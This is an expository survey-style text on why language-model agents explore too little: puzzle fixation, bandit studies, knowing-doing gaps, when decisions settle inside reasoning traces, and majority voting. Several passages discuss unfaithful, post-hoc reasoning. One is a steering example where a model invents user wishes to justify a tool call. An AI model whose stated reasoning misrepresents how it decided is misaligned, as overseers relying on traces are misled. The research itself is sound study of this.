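Claude Sonnet 4.6 also encountered a stuck gate, in a puzzle set in a laundry. In an excerpt from its fourth attempt, the trace describes the rear gate as rusty and lists a metal pipe, a dolly and a coin as having failed. It includes the idea of lubricating the latch with detergent, but the rules now forbid that. The trace then lists two more options, combining the detergent with another tool or trying a rolling basket. The command applies the rolling basket to the gate. In the next step of the excerpt, the trace returns to the detergent and the coin, and ends with a plan to make a lubricated pipe.

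The puzzle's first phase has four solutions: loosening a rusted handle with detergent, opening a vent grate with a coin, moving one of the machines with the dolly, and working out a passcode. Over its four attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found only the detergent and coin solutions, though the dolly was among the tools it had already tried on the gate. The researchers also mention a "lucky number" among the candidates in the trace. It may have been a clue to the passcode, but the agent kept working on the gate.

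*Beyond One Path* treats these options as one mechanism, "lubrication or leverage", but those are two mechanism families, as they were at the garden gate. The options share a target, since all of them are ways to open the rear gate and none is to go in another way. The excerpt therefore shows fixation on an object at least as clearly as fixation on a mechanism. It also combines the two failures, because the agent was swapping tools and one of those tools would have worked somewhere else.

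### Models that list widely and models that list little

The researchers sort the strongest model from each family into two groups. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B write down many ideas but tend to act on variations of one. GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick focus on the immediate obstacle and often never write down the option they need.

The Zombie Lab puzzle shows the difference between naming an alternative and acting on it. An infected crowd blocks the entrance to a laboratory, and a journal suggests that fire once cleared the door. One solution is to build a firebomb from a glass bottle, solvent and a strip of cloth. GPT-5.4 noticed the fire clue but then used a fire extinguisher on the crowd. It also tried the solvent and a pistol directly, but never proposed building anything. Llama 4 Maverick wrote in its trace that an extinguisher is the opposite of fire, but used it on the crowd anyway.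 Claude Sonnet 4.6 examined a gown, a rag, a mask, the bottle and the solvent, which together supply most of the parts for a disguise or a firebomb, but never combined any of them.

The two groups need different fixes. Asking for more candidates might lead GPT-5.4 to propose the firebomb it missed, but it would help less with a model that already names the parts in its trace and doesn't act on them.

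However, the evidence for the two groups is thin. The prompt required exactly two lines, a thought and an action, so an option missing from the one-line thought might well have appeared in a longer trace. The descriptions of the groups also rely heavily on excerpts that the researchers selected.

The researchers attribute both failures to the model having the goal and its earlier failures in the prompt when it generates options, which they say makes it filter out alternatives before they become candidates. This explanation fits the firebomb's absence from GPT-5.4's trace. It fits less well with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B, which the researchers describe as naming an option in the trace and then doing something else. Their remedy, an agent called ReDNA that is meant to generate options without considering the goal, found more solutions with all four models they tried. But ReDNA also keeps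 a record of failures for each object and runs both stages in a single call to the model, so its success does not isolate the cause.

Limited memory is another possible cause. Each agent had access to only its last ten steps, while attempts averaged 25 to 36 steps, depending on the model. An agent could easily lose a clue or the record of an approach it had already tried.

### Bandits and the upper-confidence rule

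Puzzles require many abilities at once, including reading clues and combining tools, while a multi-armed bandit only requires choosing between trying something new and repeating what has worked. In this problem, named after slot machines, each arm gives a random reward around a fixed average that the player doesn't know. The player tries to collect as much as possible in a limited number of pulls.

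In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) presented the arms as buttons with color names. On each of 50 turns, the model saw its earlier choices and rewards, wrote brief reasoning, and named one button. The researchers tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

They compared the models with a standard method called the upper-confidence rule, which gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest. In the simple version that appears in their worked examples, the score is

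U = x̄ + √(1/n)

where x̄ is the button's average reward so far and n is the number of times the player has pressed it. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, and it shrinks with every press. A button that nobody has pressed counts as having an infinite score, so the rule tries every button once before it repeats any.

Suppose the red button has given an average reward of 0.60 over nine presses, and the blue button gave 0.40 on its only press. Red scores 0.60 + 0.33 = 0.93 and blue scores 0.40 + 1 = 1.40, so the rule selects blue. If blue then gives 0.30, its average falls to 0.35 and its score to 1.06, which is still above red's. If it gives 0.20 on the next press, its score drops to 0.88 and the rule selects red. A player who always chose the higher average would have pressed red every time and never learned whether blue's first reward was bad luck.

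### Buttons that nobody pressed

With ten buttons and written reasoning, the 2B model pressed 40 percent of the buttons at least once in 50 turns, and the two larger models pressed 65 percent. Without written reasoning, all three pressed about 25 percent. Coverage stopped growing after roughly ten turns because the models kept returning to whichever button had given the best reward so far. With twenty buttons, the largest models covered 45 percent.

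Coverage also depended on how the arms were labeled. When the arms had numbers instead of colors, the 27B model's coverage rose to almost 90 percent with ten arms and to 60 percent with twenty, so a coverage figure measured with one set of labels may not hold for another.

Low coverage is also not always a mistake. With twenty buttons, the 9B and 27B models lost less reward than the upper-confidence rule, which spent 20 of its 50 turns pressing each button once. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short run. Over a longer run, the turns spent testing every button matter less, and failing to find a good button loses more reward. When the researchers made the 27B model try every button at the start, it performed nearly as well as the rule, so it could use the information once it had it.

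The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever action was most frequent in its history. To test this, Schmied and colleagues took histories of random choices, repeated the last action up to 100 times, and recorded which action the model favored next. After many repetitions, the 2B model chose the most frequent action 96 percent of the time, even when another button in the history had given higher rewards. The 27B model did so 14 percent of the time, but it strongly favored the button with the highest rewards instead. The researchers call the 2B model's tendency frequency bias and suspect that it comes from training on text, where continuing a pattern is usually correct. In an agent, this bias could reinforce itself, since each repeated command adds another copy to the history. This may contribute to loops like the repeated failed commands in ALFWorld, though nobody has tested that link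 directly.

### Correct scores, different buttons

The knowing-doing gap is the difference between what a model correctly works out and what it then does. To study it, Schmied and colleagues prompted the 27B model to write out the upper-confidence rule, calculate every button's score, and then act on the result. They ran this on 64 bandits for 50 turns each. Because the model was poor at exact arithmetic, they counted its reasoning as correct if the button with the highest calculated score was the right one.

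By this standard, 87 percent of the reasoning was correct. When the reasoning was correct, 58 percent of the actions that followed were greedy and 21 percent were optimal. The paper's introduction instead gives 64 percent for greedy actions, and its appendix gives 89 percent for correct reasoning. With either set of figures, the model usually failed to press the button that its own calculation favored.

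An optimal action is pressing the button with the highest score overall. A "greedy" action here is pressing the highest-scoring button among those the model has already tried, when that button is not also the best overall. A greedy action can therefore occur only when the model has never pressed the best-scoring button. In that case, the model calculated that a new button scored highest but pressed a familiar one, so it identified an alternative without acting on it.

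Under this definition, the 58 percent measures how long the model leaves new buttons untried, not how many separate lapses it makes. Leaving one button untried for 40 turns can produce 40 greedy actions. "Optimal" means only that the action agreed with the upper-confidence rule, which was not always the most profitable strategy over 50 turns.

The scores in the Gemma experiment do not show where the calculation stops affecting the model's choice. The model might conclude that it should press orange and then output red, or it might calculate orange's score correctly and still conclude that red is better. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) argues for the second kind of error in its own experiments, where agents generally carried out the decisions they stated but drew wrong conclusions from their reasoning.

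*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) offers a different explanation. Some good strategies require an agent to choose at random in the right proportions, and language models are bad at this even when they can state the proportions. This may well hurt them in games where an opponent can exploit a predictable player. But it explains the Gemma result poorly, because the upper-confidence rule involves no randomness and any untried button would have satisfied it.

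### What has changed with newer models

Later work on small models finds similar weaknesses, but in varying proportions. *PaperGuide* (2026) ran a three-arm version of the knowing-doing test on Qwen2.5-7B. The model's reasoning was correct in only 13.7 percent of steps, and it acted correctly in 41.6 percent of those, so working out the answer was a larger obstacle than acting on it.

Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, gave Llama-3.1 8B a bandit task with 500 turns. At temperatures from 0 to 1, the model never chose the best arm in the second half of between 85 and 90 percent of runs, compared with 46.5 percent for a simple greedy program. At a temperature of 1.5, these failures disappeared and the model chose the best arm 67.5 percent of the time, although it also produced more invalid actions. Extra randomness evidently does less damage when each action is only a short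 label than it does in long text.

The clearest improvement is in *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026), which tested Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on three-armed bandits. When the arms had meaningless names such as "f4tjo5", Qwen and Gemini explored about as well as the upper-confidence-bound rule. OLMo still explored poorly unless the prompt described the task as a bandit.

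The problem returned when the arms had meaningful names. In one condition, the researchers called the arms "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest" but swapped the names of the best and worst, so "Highest" gave the least reward. Qwen3-32B then lost 71 to 90 percent of the maximum it could have lost, depending on the setting, compared with 15 or 16 percent under meaningless names. Gemini lost only 17 to 27 percent with the swapped names, but 56 percent when it had to recommend clothes from misleading descriptions. When the names were accurate, Qwen chose the best arm almost immediately, and exploring would only have wasted turns.

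The models also explored far more after a negative reward than after a positive one, even when the differences between the arms were the same. They seem to have treated a positive reward as success, whether or not a better arm was available.

This experiment is small, with three arms, ten runs per condition and no noise in the main comparisons, but it narrows the earlier finding. Some newer models can explore a simple bandit properly, but a familiar word can stop them. Outside experiments, options nearly always have familiar names. For example, a crowbar looks like the right tool for a stuck gate before anyone has tried it, so an agent may never collect the evidence that it is the wrong one.

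Written reasoning helps less with deciding what to try than with interpreting the results. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) measured the two skills separately. Players had four buttons, one of which showed red 90 percent of the time and the others half the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player had to identify the odd one. Extended reasoning cut the losses from poor final judgments by 10.9 percentage points, but the losses from poor choices of what to press by only 3.0. Every model chose its presses less well than people did on average. The best strategy in this game is to keep pressing the button that seems most likely to be the odd one, so the models' poorer choices are not evidence of greediness.

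*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that reasoning brought models' deliberate exploration up to human levels when the rewards stayed fixed, but that the models still explored less effectively than people when the rewards changed over time.

### Correct diagnoses in longer tasks

None of these studies repeats the ten-button knowing-doing test on a frontier model, but work on more realistic tasks finds a related gap. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had agents manage the inventory of an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks. Hidden problems such as port congestion or a failing supplier produced noisy symptoms, and each week the agent had to explain what it thought was happening before placing an order.

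Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 identified between 84 and 88 percent of the hidden problems, usually within a week. Their results differed far more than their diagnoses. Deb and Krishnan scored each run as

skill = (C_base − C_agent) / (C_base − C_ref)

where C_base is the cost of a simple ordering rule that ignores the symptoms, C_agent is the agent's cost, and C_ref is the average cost of a statistical program that sees the same symptoms as the agent. In one run, these costs were $9,101, $8,539 and $6,932, for a skill of 0.26. On average, GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.49, but Grok 4.5 scored −0.13 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro −0.23. The last two would have saved money, on average, by using the simple rule.

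In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly recognized that the port was congested. Its shelves had been empty for two weeks, but it stopped ordering by sea because 104 units were already on their way, even though many of them were held up by that same congestion. In another run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the opposite mistake, buying so much protection against a two-week canal closure that the costs continued long after the canal reopened. Neither model was greedily repeating the action that had worked best so far, so the gap between diagnosis and action can have more than one cause.

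During long disruptions, 34 to 43 percent of the weeks with a correct diagnosis still ended with too little stock. That figure exaggerates the failure to act, because some shortages resulted from orders placed weeks earlier, and severe problems are both easier to notice and harder to manage. Stock therefore ran out more often in weeks when the agent recognized a problem than in weeks when it missed one. The reference program had the exact probabilities behind the simulation, while the agents had only a description in words, so part of the gap in skill may reflect the agents' lack of those probabilities. Each model played each scenario once.

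The measured gap is smaller in medicine. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) looked for cancer treatment cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned the correct next step but its final decision did not follow it. The share of such cases ranged from 3.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 9.1 percent for Qwen 3.6-Plus. In one common pattern, two or three treatments were acceptable, and the model listed the right one but then asked for more information instead of choosing. Models with small gaps committed more readily to an action, often the wrong one, so Gemini's low figure does not indicate better judgment. Measuring only how often a model acts on a correct option in its trace would favor models that commit too quickly.

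*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) also finds that, in simple grid worlds, the model sometimes fails even though it has the information it needs. The paper traces how the preferred action becomes more definite around a commitment point as the model reasons.

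## When the choice of action settles during reasoning

An agent's trace may mention the oilcan while the agent could still decide to use it, or when the agent is already almost certain to pry the gate open. The wording can be the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers have to find out which action the model would take at each point in the trace and what would change it.

### How researchers look for a decision inside a trace

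Forced answering is the most direct way to find when a model settles on an action. Researchers cut a trace off partway, append text that calls for an immediate answer, and record the probability the model assigns to each action. Repeating this at many points in the trace shows how those probabilities change. Each measurement shows what the model would do if it had to act at that point, which can differ from what it would do after finishing the trace.

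Another method uses the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the network computes for each token. A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts the eventual action from these numbers. A typical probe estimates the probability of an action as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

where x is the list of activations and w is a list of weights, which the researchers fit to examples with known outcomes. Studies often score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random case of one action above a random case of the other. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A high score shows that the activations contain information about the action, but not that the model uses it.

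Steering tests whether a difference in activations influences a model's decision. Researchers subtract the average activations before "no" decisions from the average before "yes" decisions, then add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it runs. If this changes more decisions than an equally large push in an unrelated direction, the activations along the yes–no direction influence the decision.

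The remaining two methods work on the text itself. In a transplant, researchers place reasoning from one decision after the prompt from another and check whether the action follows the reasoning or the prompt. In resampling, they have the model generate several continuations from the same point in the text and count how often the action differs.

### A choice that settles halfway through

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* applies forced answering to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. In a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text, the model must pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step, the prompt shows the whole grid, and the model reasons before it moves left, right, up or down. The researchers forced a move at up to 80 points in each reasoning trace, for 1,276 decisions in all.

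In the first tenth of a trace, the move that the model eventually made had an average probability of 0.35. By the final quarter, this had risen to 0.92. The paper defines the commitment point as the earliest tested position after which the most probable move never changes. The median commitment point came 49 percent of the way through the trace, and the most probable move had changed 6.0 times on average before it. In 753 decisions, the model explicitly stated its chosen move in the trace. The commitment point came before that statement in 99.87 percent of these cases, by a median of 523 tokens.

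By the time the model announces a move in its trace, then, the choice has usually been stable for some time. The first mention of a possible move, by contrast, usually came before the choice had settled. It appeared at a median of 30 percent of the trace, and only 37 percent of decisions had settled before it.

The commitment point can be identified only in hindsight. Every trace has one by definition, even if the leading move last switched just before the end. Even when the eventual move already had a probability above 0.9, there was still an 8.9 percent chance that the leading move would switch at least once more.

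The model apparently defaults to moving right and needs more text to choose another direction. In decisions that ended in a move to the right, the model already gave that move an average probability of 0.66 before any reasoning. In decisions that ended in a move up or down, it gave the eventual move only 0.14. Moves to the right also settled earliest, at 39 percent of the trace, and moves down settled latest, at 61 percent.

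Moving away from the default does not always help. The researchers counted 182 switches from a worse move to one on a shortest path, and 161 in the opposite direction. They also asked the model about nearby walls, the key and the door as the trace progressed. New preferences rarely came from correcting a mistake about the grid, since only 14 of the 682 switches between moves coincided with a change in whether any of these answers was correct.

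### What the belief-action gap measures

The paper's title refers to a separate measure, which compares the agent's move with what its own information and preferences would recommend. The researchers first use probes to estimate how likely the model "believes" each position in the grid to be. Then they infer how much it values each position from the moves it makes, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. For a chosen move a, the gap is

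R = max E[g(a′)] − E[g(a)]

where g is the inferred value of the position that a move leads to, E averages over the positions where the agent might be, and the maximum is over all four moves a′.

In the paper's constructed example, moving right has an expected value of 2.47 and moving up, the best move, has 3.95, a gap of 1.48. An agent that knew its exact position before choosing could expect 5.34, but the additional 1.39 is the value lost to uncertainty and does not count toward the gap.

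Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. On grid states not seen in training, the probes' accuracy at identifying the agent's exact position fell from 34.8 percent before reasoning to 13.1 percent after it. The paper therefore attributes the smaller gap to a closer match between the move and the agent's preferences, rather than to a clearer representation of the agent's position.

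Part of the drop may come from the measure itself. The researchers inferred values separately for each condition, using the moves the model made in that condition. These values predicted 29.2 percent of new moves before reasoning and 45.2 percent after it. Values that predict the moves better will tend to make the moves look more consistent. Averaging over a wider spread of possible positions can also bring the expected values of the four moves closer together.

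### Early in some tasks, late in others

The halfway figure varies between models. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) used forced answering on mathematics, logic and science questions to find the sentence that raised the model's confidence most. For gpt-oss-20b, this sentence came 43 to 68 percent of the way through the trace, depending on the dataset. For Google's Gemma 4 26B, it often came only 13 to 23 percent of the way through.

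They also found a sharper transition than the one in the grid world. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on one set of mathematics problems, the largest one-sentence jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Some of this sharpness may come from the choice of traces. The researchers excluded cases where the model could answer correctly without reasoning or where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5, so every remaining trace had a large rise.

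On addition problems, the answer settles much later. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, interrupted Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, at each step of its written work on four- and six-digit sums. The model could often give the right total straight from the prompt. After the first few steps it usually could not, and its accuracy recovered only near the end. Halfway through, at most 18.8 percent of traces in any version of the experiment had reached a correct answer that stayed correct. Dalton's definition of commitment makes it look later, because a trace that settles on a wrong total counts as never settling.

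The dip in the middle also points to a problem with forced answering. If a trace breaks off after "write down 0, carry 1", the model is likely to continue with a partial result, even if it could still work out the full sum. Similarly, interrupting a grid-world trace during a sentence about what lies to the left may briefly raise the probability of moving left, so some of the six switches may reflect the topic of the latest sentence rather than a real change of plan.

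How early a model settles on an answer depends partly on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer to a multiple-choice question: a probe, forced answering, and a second language model that was given only the reasoning trace so far. On general-knowledge questions, the first two methods were accurate almost from the start, long before the second model could identify an answer in the text. On graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. This difference between question types was clearer for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS 120B.

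Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found a similar pattern in five small models answering yes-or-no questions. Before the models wrote any reasoning, probes predicted whether they would find an anachronism in a sentence, with an AUROC of at least 0.988. For logical deduction, where written reasoning improved accuracy most, the AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.88. A model's answer seems to settle early when the model could have answered without written reasoning, and later when it needs the reasoning to work out the answer.

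### Decisions before the first word

One of the most common decisions an agent makes is whether to use a tool. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B just before the first reasoning token. The probes predicted whether the model would call a tool with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four model-benchmark pairs and above 0.95 in three of them. The predictions became less accurate early in the reasoning and then recovered. In more than 80 percent of cases, the prediction made before the reasoning matched the one made at the end.

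The paper reports that steering reversed the decision in 7 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. With reasoning turned on and the strongest steering, the range was 11 to 79 percent. Steering along an unrelated direction of similar size reversed none.

Steering changed the reasoning traces as well as the decisions. In one example, the user asked to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally declined. Under steering, it treated the volume control as a way to play the song and set the volume to 100. On one benchmark, two language-model judges agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of them, the trace relied on invented facts or user wishes.

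This is good evidence that a trace can justify a decision that came from somewhere else. It is weaker evidence that the decision was final before the reasoning began, because the researchers applied the push throughout the reasoning. The probe result also has a simpler explanation. The prompt lists the tools, so a probe may score well by detecting whether one of them fits the request, which is more a fact about the prompt than a decision by the model.

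Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, controlled for this and obtained a very different result. Their agent follows a conversation among several people and decides whether to speak or stay silent. A probe on Qwen3-8B's activations before reasoning had an AUROC of 0.664, barely above the 0.631 of a classifier that used only the words of the conversation. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning trace, then rose to 0.976 at the end. Versions of the model trained further with reinforcement learning showed the same difference between the start and end.

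The final score is hard to interpret because the model has usually written its conclusion by the end of a trace, and the probe may just be detecting those words. The study also sampled only four positions within the trace, and it found a modest signal before reasoning began on longer conversations. Still, the low scores through the first three quarters of the trace are hard to reconcile with a decision that was fixed from the start.

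Training can move the decision to the prompt. When Mendi and Bent trained the same model to answer directly, without reasoning, a probe at the prompt had an AUROC of 0.997. Without this training, the model needed its reasoning trace, and with reasoning turned off it spoke in 98.9 percent of the cases where it should have stayed silent. Tool use and the timing of a remark may therefore differ for the same reason as general knowledge and graduate science, which is that the first of each pair is easy to judge from the prompt and the second is not.

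### Where differences between runs come from

Probes applied before the first word compare different prompts, whereas action diversity concerns repeated runs from the same prompt. Until the model samples its first token, these runs have the same text and, apart from tiny numerical differences, the same activations, so a probe makes the same prediction for all of them. If one run ends with the crowbar and another with the oilcan, the difference must come from the tokens the model sampled along the way.

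The ALFWorld counts in *State-OPD* show how much of that difference comes from the trace. All sixteen responses gave the same command at 88.5 percent of states when the trace was held fixed, but at only 44.3 percent with new traces.

Information theory offers a way to express this. If A is the action and Z is the trace, the total entropy of the actions at one state splits into two parts:

H(A) = H(A | Z) + I(A; Z)

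The first part is the variety that remains once the trace is known. The second, called the mutual information, is the variety that comes from differences between traces. In the earlier example of sixteen runs at the gate, the total was about 0.82. If each trace fully determined its command, the first part would be zero and the second would be the full 0.82. The ALFWorld experiment counted distinct commands and did not calculate these two parts, but its results are close to that extreme, because sampling the command again after a trace is complete rarely produces a new one.

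One trace that lists ten options is a poor substitute for ten traces when the goal is varied actions, because the command generally follows from how the trace ends.

The experiment does not show where in the trace the runs diverge. A trace often ends by naming the chosen command, which the model then only has to copy. Resampling from successive points in the trace would locate the divergence. The grid-world results suggest that much of it would come before the midpoint, at least for that model and task.

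A model can also recommend the same action across separate reasoning traces, even when that action is wrong. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. Driving is the right answer, because the car has to be there. In 210 runs with various instructions, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times. With reasoning turned on, it recommended walking in 85 to 100 percent of sampled runs under each set of instructions, even though the text before the recommendation usually discussed both options.

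Jo also looked for the choice just before the recommendation, using a second language model trained to answer questions about activations. Its output was "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 readings from unrelated text. The output was also "walk" for five of the six runs that went on to recommend driving, so the first model may default to walking and occasionally switch late. The samples are very small, and the method depended heavily on how Jo phrased the question, so the consistent wrong answers are much firmer evidence than the readings.

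Separate traces may even consider the same rejected answers. Scalena and colleagues recorded the answers that gpt-oss-20b temporarily favored before settling on a final one, then compared traces for the same mathematics problem. The median overlap was 0.71, measured as the number of temporary answers two traces shared divided by the number that appeared in either. For example, two traces that considered seven temporary answers between them and shared five would have about this overlap. Plans for a gate might overlap less, because mathematics problems have a single correct answer and some typical mistakes.

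### Reasoning as justification and reasoning as cause

The trace may justify a choice the model has already made, or it may help produce that choice. The "Baby Shark" trace fits the first interpretation, as do the hundreds of tokens the grid-world agent writes between settling on a move and announcing it. The best evidence for the second comes from transplanted reasoning.

In the grid world, the researchers placed part of the trace from one decision after the prompt from another decision that had ended in a different move, then forced the model to choose immediately. The move from the decision that supplied the trace had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move from the decision that supplied the prompt. This held even with just the first tenth of a trace. Early sentences mostly describe the grid, so the model may have been acting on the trace's description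 rather than the grid in its prompt.

The researchers could change the model's choice by adding one sentence saying that, on a second look, the correct move was the current runner-up. The forced choice always switched to the suggested move when the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and it still switched 62.5 percent of the time when that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the choice in only 9.6 percent of cases, so the content mattered, not just the interruption.

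The commitment point therefore marks only where the model stopped changing its preferred move in the trace it happened to write. A different next sentence could have changed that preference. However, the researchers forced a move right after the added sentence. If the model had been free to continue, it might have checked the grid and returned to its earlier move.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, found a similar dependence in models that control vehicles from camera images. When they replaced a model's reasoning with an incorrect trace but kept the images the same, its navigation score fell from 72.14 to 11.84 percent. A version they trained to choose an action first and explain it afterward performed better. So a trace can strongly influence the action without being necessary for a good one.

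Transplanting reasoning or planting errors in it shows how the text can affect a model's answer, but not how much it normally does. Cox and colleagues tested both. When they replaced the model's reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20 percent of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. When they substituted reasoning that argued for the wrong answer, more than half of the answers about anachronisms changed in every model. Models can therefore follow misleading reasoning when it is supplied, but they may rarely write reasoning of their own that would overturn their first inclination.

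The effects of removing text are also hard to interpret. Mendi and Bent found that cutting traces in half changed 27.7 percent of decisions about whether to speak, while replacing the whole trace with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3 percent. Much of the effect came from disrupting the usual format, since the model tends to speak almost every time without a proper trace. The 12.6 percentage point difference between the two conditions is a better estimate of what the first half of the reasoning contributed.

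Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in reasoning traces, either before or after the point where confidence jumped. When they changed 20 percent of the numbers before that point, the final answer stayed the same in 61 percent of runs, compared with 95 percent when they changed the same share after it. The comparison is biased toward a higher figure for the later changes, because those runs kept the intact reasoning from before the jump, while the others ended at the jump and had no later text to correct the errors. The results still show that the later part of a trace usually has little effect once the earlier part has produced an answer.

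Edits to activations give less consistent results. In the grid world, steering toward a particular move succeeded 3.6 percent of the time, no better than a random direction, even though the researchers could predict from the same activations how decided the model was. Replacing the activations of the last twelve reasoning tokens with those from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8 percent of cases. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that removing the direction associated with the answer had larger effects, changing whether the answer was correct in up to 55 percent of cases for one 32-billion-parameter model. A failed edit may only mean that the researchers changed the wrong layer or direction, so the grid-world result does not rule out that those activations influence the choice.

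The two readings are compatible because they fit different comparisons. Across different prompts, many decisions are predictable before the trace begins, and the trace often goes on to support them. Across repeated runs of the same prompt, only the sampled text can make the actions differ, so the trace must be a cause of the difference. But an early sentence that happens to mention the crowbar first may affect the choice as much as a good reason would.

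### What a listed option tells the reader of a trace

Researchers call a trace faithful when it reflects the process that produced the action. A list of options can be unfaithful even if every option on it is sensible, because it implies that the model could have chosen any of them, which may never have been true. None of these studies reports how probable each option was when the model listed it, so any inference from a list is indirect.

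When a reasoning trace lists an option, the safest inference is that the model can produce it. If a trace at the gate mentions oiling the hinges, a search program could try that, or a later prompt could ask for it. But the mention is only weak evidence of how often the agent would oil them.

An option's position in the trace also gives some indication of whether it is still open. An option near the start of a trace on a hard problem has a fair chance of being open. One that appears after the model has stated a choice probably does not, even if the sentence begins with "wait" or "alternatively". Scalena and colleagues found such hedging common after the answer had settled. Boppana and colleagues found that reconsiderations occurred mostly in responses where the model's confidence shifted substantially at some point, but not consistently at the moment of the shift. Signs of doubt are therefore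 more informative about the response as a whole than about the option they introduce.

With access to the model, the simplest test is to cut the trace just after the sentence that names the oilcan, let the model continue from there many times, and count how often it issues each command. If it oils the hinges in several continuations, it could still choose that action at the cut. If it pries the gate every time, oiling the hinges was probably already very unlikely, although a small sample can miss a rare action.

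## How voting and best-of-n selection turn many candidates into one action

If one sampled trace at the gate ends in prying and another ends in oiling, the program must still choose one command. It can take a vote among the candidates, or it can have an evaluator score them and execute the highest-scoring one, which is best-of-n selection. Both rules start from varied candidates, but as the number of candidates grows, both tend to make the agent's actions more alike from one run to the next.

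### Self-consistency: many traces, one answer

Voting among reasoning traces goes back to *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). The method has three steps. A program prompts the model to reason before it answers, and samples several traces for the same question. It then extracts the final answer from each trace, discards the reasoning, and returns the most common answer:

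â = argmaxₐ Σ 1(aᵢ = a)

Here aᵢ is the answer at the end of trace i, and 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if that answer equals a and 0 otherwise.

In one of the paper's examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. When the model always took the most probable token, it answered 40. One sampled trace subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both arrived at 25, so they counted as two votes for the same answer.

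Wang, Wei and colleagues expected correct reasoning traces to reach the same answer by different routes, and incorrect ones to give different answers. Self-consistency thus varies the reasoning but is meant to end in agreement on one answer. With 40 traces per question, it raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5 to 74.4 percent on grade-school math word problems. Five or ten traces usually gave most of the gain.

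Voting remains very common, according to *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (2026), but its gains look smaller on stronger models. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) found that voting over 20 traces added only 0.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on questions that require facts from several documents. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 15 traces raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 98 to 99.6 percent, which removed four fifths of its errors but used about 15 times as many tokens. Loo concludes that routine voting has become wasteful, although Gemini 2.5 Pro could have gained at most 2 points on MATH-500.

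Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, allowed for this ceiling when comparing eight open models on the same benchmark. Using eight traces instead of one removed about a quarter of the remaining errors, both for models that reasoned at length and for those that did not.

### Why a larger vote makes runs more alike

Suppose 60 percent of traces at the gate end in prying and 40 percent in oiling. In each run, the program samples n traces and executes the command with the most votes. If n is odd, the probability that prying wins is

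P(n) = Σ C(n, k) 0.6ᵏ 0.4ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum covers every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces out of n. With five votes, prying wins if it gets three, four or five of them, and those probabilities are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078. They add up to 0.68.

| Votes in each run | Runs that pry | Entropy of the action | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.97 bits | 52% |
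| 5 | 68% | 0.90 bits | 57% |
| 25 | 85% | 0.62 bits | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 0.14 bits | 96% |

Entropy in bits uses base-2 logarithms, so an even split between two actions has an entropy of 1. The last column is the sum of the two actions' squared probabilities, which *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) uses for the chance that two samples agree. In a run with 101 votes, about 40 of the traces end in oiling, but the agent almost always pries.

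The same thing happens with more than two actions, as long as one is the most common. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that the vote misses the most common answer with a probability of at most

(m − 1) e^(−nγ²/2)

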